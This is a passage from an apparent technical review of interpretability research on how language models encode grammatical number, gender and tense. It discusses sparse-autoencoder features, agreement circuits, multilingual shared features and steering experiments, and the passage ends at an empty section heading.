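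In Gemma and Pythia, removing a plural feature from a plural noun has a much larger effect than adding it to a singular noun. Gemma's we:18 is an extreme case, with a strength within relative clauses of 0.64 when removed and −0.04 when added. Pythia has eight such features for agreement across a relative clause, and their strengths add up to 3.60 for removal but only 0.79 for addition. A sum far above 1 means that the effects overlap, so removing one feature already does much of what removing another would do. This is what one would expect if the model favours a plural verb only when several signs of plurality are present together. Removing one sign from a plural noun would then be enough to undo that preference, while adding one to a singular noun would not be enough to create it.

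Llama's main feature has the opposite asymmetry. Adding we:440 to a singular noun shifts the verb preference 67–96% of the way to plural, while removing it from a plural noun leaves much of the plural preference in place. Llama's weaker features have about equal strengths in both directions. Solinsky and Pakhomov report the main feature's asymmetry as an exception, but it isn't evidence against the plural being marked. A single feature that is nearly enough to produce plural verbs is plainly a mark, and the plural preference that remains after its removal could come from other marks. The evidence for a privative contrast is that the features are high on plurals, which is true in all three models. Apart from that, the models seem to differ in how the marks combine.

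The one real exception in the embeddings is Llama's we:5548, which is high on singular nouns and has a strength of 0.32 in both directions for agreement within a relative clause. Pythia-70M also has noun features that are high on singulars, but they came up only in the sentences with long relative clauses. Perhaps the model marks singulars explicitly there because a default is less reliable over a long distance, though nobody has tested this.

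Pythia has eight features for grammatical number, while the larger models, Gemma and Llama, have three and four, even though their SAEs contain more features overall. Solinsky and Pakhomov take this as a hopeful sign that representations become simpler as models grow. But the comparison covers only three models, all from different developers, so it is too early to call this a trend.

The SAE may also help make the singular look like a default. Its training discourages negative activations, which is why Solinsky and Pakhomov read "high on plural, low on singular" as presence and absence. But if singular nouns share some property with most other tokens, the SAE's constant vector b can supply it, and no singular feature will appear even though the model has the information. Research on neurons, covered in a later section, describes number as one signed direction with singular and plural at opposite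 ends.

### Earlier evidence for a singular default

Some support comes from a different kind of network and a different method. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) split each prediction of an LSTM trained on Wikipedia into the part that came from a chosen phrase and the part that came from elsewhere, including the network's built-in constants. Using only the constants, on sentences like "The boys near the car greet", the network chose the right verb for at least 98.8% of singular subjects and at most 7% of plural ones. Without the constants, it was right for almost all plural subjects but only 60.5–72.7% of singular ones. The constants nearly always favoured a singular verb, so the network needed evidence from the subject to choose a plural one.

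Jumelet and colleagues found that the LSTM defaults to the singular, even though in its training text the plural forms of the test verbs occurred more than five times as often as the singular forms.

*Language acquisition* (2023) reports that other language models instead favour plural verbs early in training, and that in some of its tests this preference never went away. This may be partly because the English plural verb is also the bare form that follows "to" and "will". A model can also favour plural verbs in its output while marking plural nouns internally, because the preference and the marking concern different words.

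Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the asymmetry comes from the language rather than the kind of system that learns it. They point out that many languages treat the plural as the marked value, and that brain studies find stronger responses to plural nouns than to singular ones. But their experiments use only English sentences. Welsh would be a good test because some of its nouns have a collective base form and take a suffix to refer to a single item. If the default follows the marking in the language, a model of Welsh should have features for the singular of those nouns.

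### Plural nouns divided by meaning

Pythia-70M has different plural features for nouns with different kinds of meaning. The feature we:108 is strongest on people and their roles, such as "women", "workers", "engineers" and "voters", and on organisations such as "companies" and "governments". We:1173 covers mostly concrete objects, such as "lamps", "wires", "boxes" and "batteries", and has a strong effect in all four sentence sets. The nouns covered by we:365 are harder to sum up, but Solinsky and Pakhomov describe them as relating to art, learning, faith and communication. They include "poems", "museums", "saints" and "textbooks".

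The lists also allow a rough check on whether these features respond to number or to spelling. The top tokens of we:108 include "men", "women" and "people", which are plural without -s, so spelling alone cannot explain that feature. The evidence is less clear for we:365, whose list includes "Davies" and "Richards", surnames that end in -s.

A search for a single "plural" feature would therefore have missed how this model stores the concept, at least as far as its SAE shows. This is also why Solinsky and Pakhomov insist on testing many sentence pairs. With only "The child plays" and "The children play", we:108 would look like a general plural feature. All of these features promote plural verbs, so dividing them by meaning has no obvious use for agreement. It may help the model predict which verb comes next, since nouns like "workers" and "wires" tend to take different verbs.

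Other features seem to be duplicates. In layer 0, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 had nearly the same effect on everything downstream, and the plural-verb features 5:attn:966 and 5:attn:993 were always active together. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that in such cases the SAE split one feature into two, a general problem that a later section discusses.

### Zero, one and two hops to the verb

In Pythia-70M, the circuits differ in how often attention has to move number from one token to another. Each such move is a hop.

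For agreement within a relative clause, the model doesn't need to move number information from an earlier token. In "The athlete that the managers", the last token is the subject of the next verb, so its number is already available at the position where the model predicts that verb. The circuit runs from the plural features of "managers" to features that affect the verb, some of which are in the layer 4 MLP and are specific to this structure.

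When other words follow the subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars", the model has two routes for carrying the subject's number forward. In the one-hop route, attention copies the number directly from "secretaries" to "cars". One example is the link from 0:mlp:134 at the subject to 5:attn:966 at the last token. For agreement across a relative clause, this link has a singularising strength of 0.75, and a single attention head in layer 5 carries 56% of the effect.

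The two-hop route passes through the token right after the subject noun ("near", or "that" in a relative clause). Two features from the attention output of layer 2 at that token have opposite effects on the verb. Feature 2:attn:4007 is high after plural nouns and raises 4:attn:429 at the last token, which promotes plural verbs. The other, 2:attn:1119, is high after singular nouns and lowers 4:attn:429. Plural nouns therefore promote plural verbs partly by weakening 2:attn:1119.

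Solinsky and Pakhomov found no routes with three or more hops and none that stop at any other token. Even in the 11-token sentences, all the important features are at the subject noun, at "that" or at the last token. Marks and colleagues used different SAEs and chose features differently, but found number detectors, clause-boundary features and verb promoters at the same three positions. The layout is therefore less likely to be an artefact of either method, though both studies used the same model and many of the same sentences.

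BERT, an older transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, offers a loose parallel. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) found that information about the subject's number is at the subject in the first layer, spread over several positions in the middle layers, and at the verb in the last layer. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and verbs. Pythia-70M does too, with plural-noun features in its early layers and plural-verb features in its late ones.

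All the routes end at the choice of verb, where the singular does have its own feature, wu:3016. Its direction raises the probability of "is", "has", "says", "includes" and many other singular verbs. The feature is on by default, and in every sentence set a plural subject acts mainly by suppressing it. Other features promote plural verbs directly but matter less. The most prominent, wu:2871, favours "are", "have" and "seem", as well as the French "sont", the Portuguese "são" and the Italian "hanno". "Default singular" therefore means different things for nouns and verbs. Most singular nouns carry no mark that affects agreement, while singular verbs have a feature that is active unless something suppresses it. Solinsky and Pakhomov did not investigate what turns wu:3016 on, which would require comparing prompts that call for a verb with prompts that don't.

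Solinsky and Pakhomov also don't know how attention picks out the right noun. Their circuits show only how number travels once the model has found the subject. They had expected to find a feature for "subject of this verb" in the query and key vectors, which determine how much weight one token gives another. To look for it, they took the layer 5 attention head that carries most of the one-hop link and ablated its 1,024 SAE features one at a time. About 11.0% of these ablations cut the link by more than half. Ablating random directions did the same 11.6% of the time, so the SAE's features were no better than chance, and they gave up this part of the analysis.

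### How a plural subject disturbs another verb

In the sentences with long relative clauses, 4:attn:429 is active at every token of the clause if the main subject is plural, not just where the main verb is expected. Marks and colleagues found number trackers in Gemma-2-2B that behave similarly.

Keeping the number available causes interference when the clause contains its own verb. In "The lawyers that the minister", the next verb should be singular to match "minister", but "lawyers" also keeps 4:attn:429 mildly active, which pushes the model towards a plural verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov set the feature to zero at the last token of such sentences, which removed much of the interference. 4:attn:429 is therefore one of the few features with evidence about a model's errors as well as its successes.

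The interference is worse when the main subject is plural and the inner one singular than when the main subject is singular and the inner one plural, as in "The lawyer that the ministers". Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute this to the two-hop route, which promotes the plural more strongly than the singular. In people, as in Pythia-70M, a plural noun disturbs a singular verb more than a singular noun disturbs a plural verb. In an experiment by Bock and Miller, which *Implicit Prosody and Cue-based Retrieval* describes, participants heard the beginning of a sentence, repeated it and completed it. They made far more agreement errors after "The key to the cabinets" than after "The keys to the cabinet". According to *Being a Participant Matters*, singular distractors rarely cause such errors. The distractor in those experiments comes between the subject and its verb, whereas "lawyers" comes before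 both "minister" and its verb.

### A feature that works but is not used

At one stage, 4:mlp:961 looked like the feature responsible for agreement across a relative clause. When Solinsky and Pakhomov set it to a high value at the last token of sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees", Pythia-70M shifted towards plural verbs. The effect held across many verb pairs and sentences, and they measured it with full-sized interventions rather than gradients.

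They then looked at the feature's values without intervening. In these sentences, its value depends on the number of the inner noun, "woman", not on that of "dogs". The main verb has to agree with "dogs", so the model cannot be using 4:mlp:961 to choose it. The model probably uses the feature for agreement within the clause, where "woman" is the subject. Forcing the feature on at the end of the clause can still produce a plural verb, because later layers respond to it wherever it occurs, but the model doesn't activate it there to choose the main verb.

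Probes have the reverse problem, which *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* addresses by removing the information and checking whether agreement gets worse. This test would also have revealed the problem with 4:mlp:961. The feature does not respond to "dogs", so removing it cannot remove the model's information that "dogs" is plural. Steering alone does not include this check. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that a feature's normal activations must fall into two separate ranges, one for contexts where its label applies and one for contexts where it doesn't, which is why they use the Cliff's delta filter.

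### Number features that gradients missed

The gradient filter was less reliable than the other steps. In an early experiment, Solinsky and Pakhomov took the 60 interventions with the largest gradients in each sentence set and looked for features that could turn a singular subject into a plural one. They found 0:mlp:47, 0:mlp:134 and 0:mlp:829 for agreement across a prepositional phrase, but only 0:mlp:134 for agreement within a relative clause. Yet when they patched the other two at full size in the relative clause sentences, both had a strong effect.

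Number features were harder to find in the embeddings of the larger models, especially for agreement within a relative clause. Solinsky and Pakhomov stopped using gradients there and calculated the strength of all 16,384 Gemma features and all 32,768 Llama features, and they found number features that the filter had rejected. The same search in Pythia's embeddings found nothing new. They think the gradients become too small by the time they reach the first layers of a deep model.

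The filter used the gradient at a single point, as attribution patching does. Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients in their main experiments, so these failures are not direct evidence about their circuits, although nobody has checked the Gemma-2-2B circuit against an exhaustive search. *RelP* (2025) offers another estimate that is faster than an exhaustive search. It replaces gradients with relevance patching, which passes a measure of each component's contribution backwards through the model, and reports that this recovers compact agreement circuits from the Pythia-70M features of Marks and colleagues. An exhaustive search is feasible for one embedding matrix, but it takes a great deal of compute for every layer and token position of a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, which is one reason the full circuits still come from Pythia-70M.

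## Number, gender and tense features shared across languages

The agreement circuits in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B were identified using English sentences, but one of the verb features that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M promotes the French "sont" and the Italian "hanno" along with "are" and "have". A multilingual model could learn a separate plural feature for each language or one that they all share. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features in the open models Llama-3-8B, whose training text is more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

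### From treebank sentences to lists of features

The sentences come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks (texts in which every word is labeled with its part of speech and grammatical categories). Brinkmann and colleagues used the 23 languages that Aya supports, which include Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Turkish as well as the larger European languages. They kept the grammatical concepts labeled in at least six languages.

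For each concept in each language, they trained a probe to predict the concept from the residual stream at layer 16, the middle of the model. They summed the activation vectors of all tokens in the sentence, a step known as pooling, and gave the probe this sum rather than the vectors of individual words.

They also trained a Gated SAE for each model at the same layer, on 250 million tokens of The Pile, which is mostly English. Each SAE has eight times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions. They used the integrated gradients method of Marks and colleagues to estimate how much each feature contributes to each probe's output. A few features accounted for most of the effect, so they kept the 32 most influential ones for each concept and language and compared the lists.

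### Overlap between languages and between concepts

For a single concept, the lists of most influential features in different languages overlap by up to 50%, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both lists. For two lists of 32, that means about 21 shared features. The overlap is greater for concepts that occur in more languages, such as number. Feature 22860 in Llama-3-8B is among the most influential features for gender in all 15 languages that inflect for it. Most features are influential in only a few languages, but most concepts have several features that are influential in nearly all languages. The two models show similar amounts of overlap, with a few exceptions such as negative polarity.

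Brinkmann and colleagues call a feature multilingual if it is on the lists of at least two languages, so a feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would qualify. Because this threshold is low, they also ranked the multilingual features by how many languages they matter in and how strong their effect is on average, and took the top quarter. Ablating all the multilingual features in Llama-3-8B reduced the probes' accuracy to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. Ablating only the top quarter reduced it to 64%. Most of the drop therefore comes from a small group of widely shared features, though the ranking also favours features with strong effects.

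The lists for different concepts overlap less than the lists for different languages, so the features on them are not merely active in sentences of every kind. The multilingual features for pairs of concepts, such as past tense and plural number, overlap by 13.9% on average, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. Singular number and masculine gender share 40.6%, which Brinkmann and colleagues explain by the many words that express both. The French pronoun "il", for example, is masculine and singular, and changing its gender or number changes the word.

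A shared gender feature is harder to interpret than a shared plural feature. Three keys are plural across languages, but a noun's gender often differs from one language to another. The word for "bridge" is feminine in German (die Brücke) and masculine in French (le pont). But words for men are masculine in nearly every language with a masculine gender, so a feature for male people would help a probe predict gender in all of those languages without representing grammatical gender itself.

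### What a pooled probe can show

A probe of this kind is linear, so its output follows directly from the SAE's decomposition of x. For a sentence of n tokens, the output before conversion to a probability is

c + w · Σₜ xₜ = c + n(w · b) + Σᵢ (w · vᵢ) Fᵢ + w · Σₜ ε(xₜ)

where w and c are the probe's learned weights and constant, and Fᵢ is the total activation of feature i over the whole sentence. The doubts about gradients in the previous section don't apply here, because the output changes in exact proportion to Fᵢ. But no part of the model lies between the features and the probe. The overlap and ablation results therefore concern what a classifier can read at layer 16, and the layers that choose the next word play no part in them.

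The total Fᵢ also discards the position of each word. "The key to the cabinets" and "the keys to the cabinet" both contain one singular and one plural noun, so a feature for plural nouns may have about the same total in each. The probe can learn whether a sentence contains a plural, but agreement depends on whether the subject is plural. The probe also cannot distinguish a feature for plural nouns from one for plural verbs, although Pythia-70M represents the two separately.

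Pooling also lets a feature that is weakly active on many tokens count as much as one that is strongly active on a few. For example, an activation of 0.5 on each of 20 tokens adds up to the same total as an activation of 10 on one. A feature that is mildly active throughout narrative prose could therefore help a probe detect past tense in many languages, because stories are mostly in the past tense. Brinkmann and colleagues guarded against this by inspecting features by hand, and found some that respond to plural nouns or to past-tense forms across languages, but they inspected only a subset.

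The fall in accuracy may overstate how much information the ablation removed. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a probe's output is +2 for plural sentences and −2 for singular ones, and that one feature contributes 5 to the plural output and 4 to the singular output. Setting that feature to zero changes the outputs to −3 and −6. The probe now classifies every sentence as singular and is right half the time, although the outputs are still 3 apart and a new threshold would separate the two groups. Training new probes after the ablation would show how much information about number remained.

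On their project page, Brinkmann and colleagues say the ablation removes the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties. The experiment supports this claim only for the probes. They acknowledge in the paper that some features that strongly affected a probe had no comparable effect on the text the model wrote.

### Changing tense, gender and number in translations

The translation experiment does involve the model's output. It covers tense, gender and number in English, French and German, and tense and number in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. Brinkmann and colleagues limited the languages and concepts so that they could check the translations by hand. They built minimal pairs from templates, partly adapted from an existing English dataset. The following are examples.

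| Concept | Language | Input pair | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | English | When Sam was at the park / When Sarah was at the park | he / she |
| Gender | German | Lukas lachte, weil / Hannah lachte, weil | er / sie |
| Number | French | Le docteur / Les docteurs | est / sont |
| Tense | Turkish | Hasan arıyor çünkü o / Hasan aradı çünkü o | hastadır / hastaydı |

The model received two sample translations followed by a sentence to translate, for example from German into English. As it wrote each token, the researchers set one SAE feature at the last position to a multiple of its highest value in 20 million tokens of multilingual web text. They left the error term ε(x) unchanged. For each concept, they picked the multilingual feature whose activations were easiest to interpret, tried several multiples and kept the one that worked best.

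To measure success, they generated each translation with and without steering, then gave both texts to the unaltered model. Steering counted as successful if the probe for the concept labeled the two texts differently, for example one as present and the other as past. They tested 64 sentences in each setting. Steering one feature was often enough to produce the other value, such as a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one, but for some concepts it often failed.

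The side effects were small by the measure they used, the share of translations in which no other concept's probe changed its label. For example, changing a sentence's tense rarely changed its number. But a steering attempt that leaves the translation unchanged also gets a perfect score, so a high score means little where the success rate is low. The measure also ignores anything without a probe, including whether the translation still has the right meaning.

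Brinkmann and colleagues then steered translations of ordinary sentences from Flores-101, a set of texts with matching translations in 101 languages. They give examples in which the tense or gender changed as intended. In other cases, steering had no useful effect or broke the output, sometimes into one token repeated endlessly. They also had to tune the steering strength separately for each concept and language, usually to values well above any the feature reaches without steering.

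The successful steering results are still stronger evidence than the probe results. When steering one feature changes the tense of translations into several languages, later layers must respond to the same direction in each language, and a classifier artifact cannot explain the new verb form. This is evidence that layer 16 has a shared "past" direction that can control the output. It is weaker evidence that the model normally uses this direction to choose a tense, because steering can also work through a feature that the model does not use for the task, like 4:mlp:961 in Pythia-70M. A stricter test would ablate the shared features while the model writes ordinary French or Turkish and count the resulting errors in agreement or tense.

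The experiment also provides no evidence about steering across scripts, because all four languages use the Latin alphabet. The paper's gender examples use personal names and the pronouns that refer to them. Changing "he" to "she" requires a feature for male or female people, so these examples provide little evidence about how the model represents the grammatical gender of French nouns such as "table", which is feminine.

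### Whether English training data favours shared features

An SAE trained mostly on English text may have no feature for a direction used only for Turkish verb endings, because that direction would rarely be active and representing it would barely improve the reconstruction. The SAE's features would capture what Turkish shares with English and leave the rest in the error term, which cannot appear in a list of 32 features. The lists would then make the languages look more alike than they are. Aya-23-8B does not provide an independent check, because its SAE was trained on the same mostly English text.

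To see how well the Llama-3-8B SAE handles other languages, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at layer 16 with their reconstructions and measured

(L_reconstructed − L_zero) / (L_original − L_zero)

where L is the model's prediction loss and L_zero is the loss with the activations set to zero. A value of 1 means that the reconstruction does no damage. The result was 0.93 for English and French, 0.90 for German, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese. The SAE thus works for all of them, but for Turkish it loses about twice as much as for English, and for Chinese two and a half times as much. How much of the loss concerns grammar is unknown.

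*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) comes closest to directly testing the effect of SAE training data. It compares pairs of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B that have the same architecture and training settings. In each pair, one SAE was trained on English Wikipedia and the other on equal shares of Wikipedia in 21 languages. The task was to steer a translation into a language other than the one in the prompt.

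The paper concludes that multilingual training consistently improves control, but its detailed results are less clear. For Gemma at layer 14, 54.4% of outputs were in the intended language with the multilingual SAE and 52.2% with the English one. For Llama at layer 15, the English SAE did better, with 60.9% against 57.0%, although the multilingual one scored slightly higher for translation quality. An SAE trained on English data can evidently still separate languages. The same may not be true of grammatical features, because the language of a text affects nearly every token, whereas a particular case ending or verb form may occur only once in several sentences. Repeating the overlap measurements with a matched pair of English and multilingual SAEs would show how far the 50% figure depends on English data.

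### Features for single languages

Other SAE studies from 2025 searched for features specific to one language. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B the same sentences in ten languages. For each language, they scored each feature by its mean activation in that language minus the average of its means in the other nine. In most languages, one feature scored far higher than the rest.

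They then ablated the top two features for each language by removing the part of the residual stream that points in those features' directions. This raised the prediction loss much more for text in that language than for other text. For French, removing both features together did more damage in some layers than the sum of removing each alone. The languages were not perfectly separated. In several layers of Gemma-2-2B, the second French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish. *LangFIR* (2026) repeated the ablation on Llama-3.1-8B with similar results for most languages, but removing the English features had almost no effect in most layers. The paper suggests that information specific to English may be entangled with general concepts. This would fit a warning by Brinkmann and colleagues that the shared grammatical features are probably biased towards English.

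These features respond to context as well as vocabulary. When Deng and colleagues placed a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence, the Spanish feature was more active on that noun than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. The effect was larger for French than for Korean.

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched all layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about 1 billion parameters, for features specific to one of 15 languages. They took the share of tokens in each language on which a feature is active, rescaled the 15 shares to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy

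−Σ pₖ ln pₖ

which is 0 for a feature active in only one language and ln 15, or about 2.7, for one equally active in all. They also required a feature to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the sample texts for its language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features common to 9 or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. Brinkmann and colleagues studied only the middle layer, so their amount of overlap may not hold near the output, where the model has to produce words of a particular language.

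A feature active on more than a tenth of all French tokens is more likely to mark the text as French than to mark a noun as feminine. Shared grammatical features and language-specific features can therefore coexist. A model could combine a general plural feature with a French feature to produce "sont", or with a German feature to produce "sind". None of these studies tested this, but the translation experiment is consistent with it, since steering the feature changed the grammar while the output stayed in the target language.

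Even in the middle of a model, where languages share features, their representations still differ. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, averaged the activations of Llama 3.2 1B over each of 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, with every sentence in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They then compared each sentence's average with the average for each language. At the first, middle and last layers, 98–99% of sentences were closest to their own language's average. The averaged activations therefore grouped sentences mainly by language, even though the three versions of each sentence have the same meaning. Averaging helps to show this because it cancels much of what varies from word to word and keeps what the words have in common.

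Some neurons and features that appear specific to a language may respond only to its script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted Hindi, Chinese and other languages into the Latin alphabet and searched again for neurons and SAE features associated with each language. In Llama 3.2 1B, the new sets usually overlapped with the original-script sets by less than 0.3, on a scale where 1 means identical, and their overlap with English was near zero. Models with 8 and 9 billion parameters showed the same separation. Shuffling the words of each sentence had a much smaller effect. These units therefore depend more on spelling than on syntax, so they are poor evidence that the model has a separate grammar for each language. However, the search selected units that respond more to one language than to others, so it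 would have missed a plural feature that works in all of them. It is still unknown whether such a feature stays active when Hindi is written in Latin letters.

### Agreement in 29 languages

The closest follow-up from 2026, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* by Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, examines attention heads instead of SAE features. It studies present-tense agreement in 29 languages, using models from the BLOOM, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. This report later describes earlier work that found a head used for agreement in both English and Spanish, and a study of BLOOM during training that traces when features common to several languages form.

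Gidi and colleagues used prompts of the form "Conjugation of the verb [infinitive] in present tense: [pronoun]", translated into each language. They patched the output of one attention head at a time from a prompt with one pronoun, such as "she", into a prompt with another, such as "I", and measured how far the model's preference moved towards the verb ending for the first pronoun. They used the results to map the important heads for each language, then correlated the maps between languages within each model.

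Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps, even when the languages were not closely related. The similarity was greatest when the measure compared the two competing verb endings directly. Similarity was much lower between these languages and ones like Swedish, where the verb stays the same for every person. In languages that mark agreement, the important heads directed 29% of their attention to the pronoun, compared with 18% in languages that don't.

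English falls in between because most of its present-tense verbs change only in the third person singular ("I walk", "she walks"). Its map became more similar to those of the fully conjugating languages for pairs of pronouns that require such a change. Sharing thus seems to depend on whether a language requires the operation, as well as on how closely the languages are related.

The study supports the general conclusion of Brinkmann and colleagues using a different method. It measures the model's own predictions, whereas their overlap result relied on probes. It does not replicate their features, though. A model can use the same head to move information about the subject in two languages but represent that information differently in each. The prompts are also explicit conjugation exercises, like those in a textbook, so the model may use some of the shared heads only for such exercises and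 not for ordinary sentences.

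## A search for features across many grammatical phenomena

Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, covered a much wider range than the studies of number, gender and tense. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for individual features that correspond to 18 linguistic phenomena, from plural nouns to metaphors and politeness. They used a public set of TopK SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers. An expanded version of the paper appeared in November 2025 as *LinguaLens*, but the scores below are from the first version.

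### Sentences with and without the phenomenon

For each phenomenon, Jing and colleagues wrote 5–10 examples in Chinese and English and 5–10 control sentences without it. OpenAI's o1 model then generated more of both, and the researchers reviewed and corrected everything by hand. The final set had 80 sentences with the phenomenon and 80 without it.

They used two kinds of control. In a minimal pair, they changed only the part of the sentence that carries the phenomenon, even if the result was ungrammatical. A "counterfactual" control is always grammatical but may differ from the original sentence in other ways.

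| Phenomenon | Original sentence | Minimal pair | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | The books on the shelf are all about history | "books" becomes "book", "are" stays | "books are" becomes "book is" |
| Genitive | The roof of the house was damaged in the storm | "of" removed | She is afraid of spiders |
| Contrast | I wanted to go out, but it was raining | "but" removed | second clause becomes "then I grabbed an umbrella" |

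Some phenomena have only counterfactual controls. Removing a linking verb, for example, leaves a string of words with no predicate, and Jing and colleagues saw no point in measuring activations on it.

### From sentences to a tracking score

To find candidates, the researchers removed features that are active on almost any text, then ranked an SAE's remaining features by the share of sentences in which each was active. They then mixed one or two control sentences into a set of about 20 examples and looked for features active on the examples but not on the controls. The right feature was usually among the top five. Half of these sentences were English and half Chinese, because many features responded in only one language and the researchers wanted features that work in both.

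The first score measures how well a feature tracks a phenomenon. If a is the share of sentences with the phenomenon on which the feature is active, and b is the same share for the controls, then

necessity = (a − b) / a

sufficiency = (a − b) / (1 − b)

Necessity is low if the feature is often active when the phenomenon is absent, and sufficiency is low if the feature is often inactive when the phenomenon is present. The Feature Representation Confidence (FRC) is their harmonic mean, 2 × necessity × sufficiency / (necessity + sufficiency). Where both kinds of control exist, the FRC is averaged over them. Despite the causal names, these scores only measure when the feature is active.

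### The intervention score

The second score measures how much the feature affects the model's writing. Jing and colleagues set the feature to 0 (ablation) or to 10 (enhancement) while the model wrote a text, and a judge compared the result with a text written without the edit. Ablation succeeds if the phenomenon becomes less prominent, and enhancement succeeds if it becomes more prominent. If p is the success rate for the chosen feature and r the rate for random features from the same layer, then

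E_enh = (p_enh − r_enh) / (1 − r_enh)

E_abl = (p_abl − r_abl) / p_abl

and the Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC) is the harmonic mean of the two.

Low FIC scores are hard to interpret because of how the formula handles negative effects, where the chosen feature did worse than random ones. It replaces a negative effect with half its absolute value, so −0.2 counts as +0.1, while an effect of exactly zero makes the whole score zero. For similes, ablating the chosen feature succeeded in 48% of cases, against 52% for random features, yet the FIC is still positive, at 6.9 out of 100.

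### Linking verbs, from sentences to intervention

A linking verb connects a subject to a description of it, like "is" in "the room is spacious" or "seems" in "she seems tired". The candidate is feature 61112 in layer 18, with a sufficiency of 90.0, a necessity of 95.0 and an FRC of 92.4, all out of 100. The first two scores look like simple proportions, with the feature active on 72 of the 80 sentences with linking verbs and inactive on 76 of the 80 controls. For those counts, the formulas would give slightly lower scores of 89.5, 94.4 and 91.9.

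One test prompted the model to describe its ideal room. Without an edit, the model answered that the room "has good ventilation and is spacious". With the feature set to 10, it wrote two sentences with "should be", and with the feature set to 0, it listed characteristics without a linking verb.

Over repeated runs, enhancement succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 24% for random features, so E_enh is 0.28 / 0.76, or 0.37. Ablation succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 40%, so E_abl is 0.08 / 0.48, or 0.17. The FIC is 22.9.

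The paper reports 50 runs per condition, which would make the ablation result a difference of four texts. There may have been only 25 runs, since the paper also mentions 25 random features and every success rate it reports is a multiple of 4%. Either way, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The enhancement result is stronger, but a value of 10 is probably far outside the feature's normal range. Jing and colleagues don't give typical values for the linking-verb feature, but their intransitive-verb feature reached 1.4 on "traveled", and their simile feature reached 3.3 on "like". As in the translation experiments by Brinkmann and colleagues, success at such high values does not show that the model normally uses the feature.

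### GPT-4o as the judge

Jing and colleagues found that people could not easily see the effect of editing one feature in one layer, so they used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as the judge. They gave it two texts, each cut to 100 tokens, and a definition of what to compare. For linking verbs, the definition covers how often the verbs occur and whether they are correct, clear and suited to the context.

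The judge's verdict can therefore reflect the quality of the writing as well as the amount of a phenomenon. Jing and colleagues suspected that this affected the results for random features, since any edit can make the text worse. When they enhanced the past-tense feature in layer 8, the model produced disconnected fragments full of past-tense verbs, but the judge counted only 12% of the enhanced texts as successes, against 4% for random features. Counting past-tense or linking verbs with a parser would separate the grammatical effect from the loss of quality. It would also avoid relying on a judge that is hard to check, since people could not easily see the differences it was asked to find.

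### Morphology, syntax and semantics compared

| Level | Phenomena and their FRC | Mean FRC | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | past tense 100, plural noun 99.4, agentive suffix (as in "teacher") 96.9 | 98.8 | 8–12 |
| Syntax | genitive 100, inversion 100, intransitive verb 94.9, transitive verb 94.7, linking verb 92.4 | 96.4 | 17–21 |
| Semantics | causality 100, progression 100, contrast 93.3, simile 92.2, metaphor 81.6 | 93.4 | 22–26 |
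| Pragmatics | politeness 98.1, discourse marker 92.5 | 95.3 | 27–31 |

Morphology has the highest mean and semantics the lowest, but metaphor accounts for most of the gap between syntax and semantics. Without metaphor, the mean for semantics is also 96.4. The remaining three phenomena, which concern the sounds of words, all scored 100.

These scores are probably too high, because Jing and colleagues selected the features for how well they separated these sentences and then scored them on the same sentences. They also chose from more than 8 million features across 32 layers, since the feature numbers go up to at least 259,762. A fair estimate would require a second set of sentences not used in the selection.

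They tested interventions for only five phenomena, and the results have little relation to the tracking scores. Politeness had an FIC of 46.9, linking verbs 22.9, causality 12.0, past tense 8.3 and similes 6.9. The past-tense feature tracked its phenomenon perfectly but had almost no effect on the output. For causality, the intervention used a different feature from the one with the perfect tracking score, although both are in layer 22. One or two phenomena per level are too few to show whether syntax is easier to control than morphology or semantics.

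Jing and colleagues suggest that ablation has weak effects because several features control the same phenomenon. For similes and for politeness, they edited up to four related features in layer 26 at once. Ablating more of these features succeeded more often, but so did ablating more random features, and the gap between the two hardly changed.

The layers in the table follow the order of the levels in a linguistics textbook, but each is the location of only one representative feature for its phenomenon. For instance, the plural-noun feature is in layer 12, but Solinsky and Pakhomov found plural features in the same model's embeddings, before the first layer.

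To test whether the features were also active in other layers, Jing and colleagues applied the SAE from one layer to the activations of the others. Most features were active across much of the model. Features inactive in the early layers were mostly semantic, and those inactive in the late layers were mostly syntactic. This supports a loose progression from form to meaning rather than a separate set of layers for each linguistic level. However, an SAE learns its directions from one layer, and the same direction may represent something else in another.

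### Words and patterns that differ between the sentence sets

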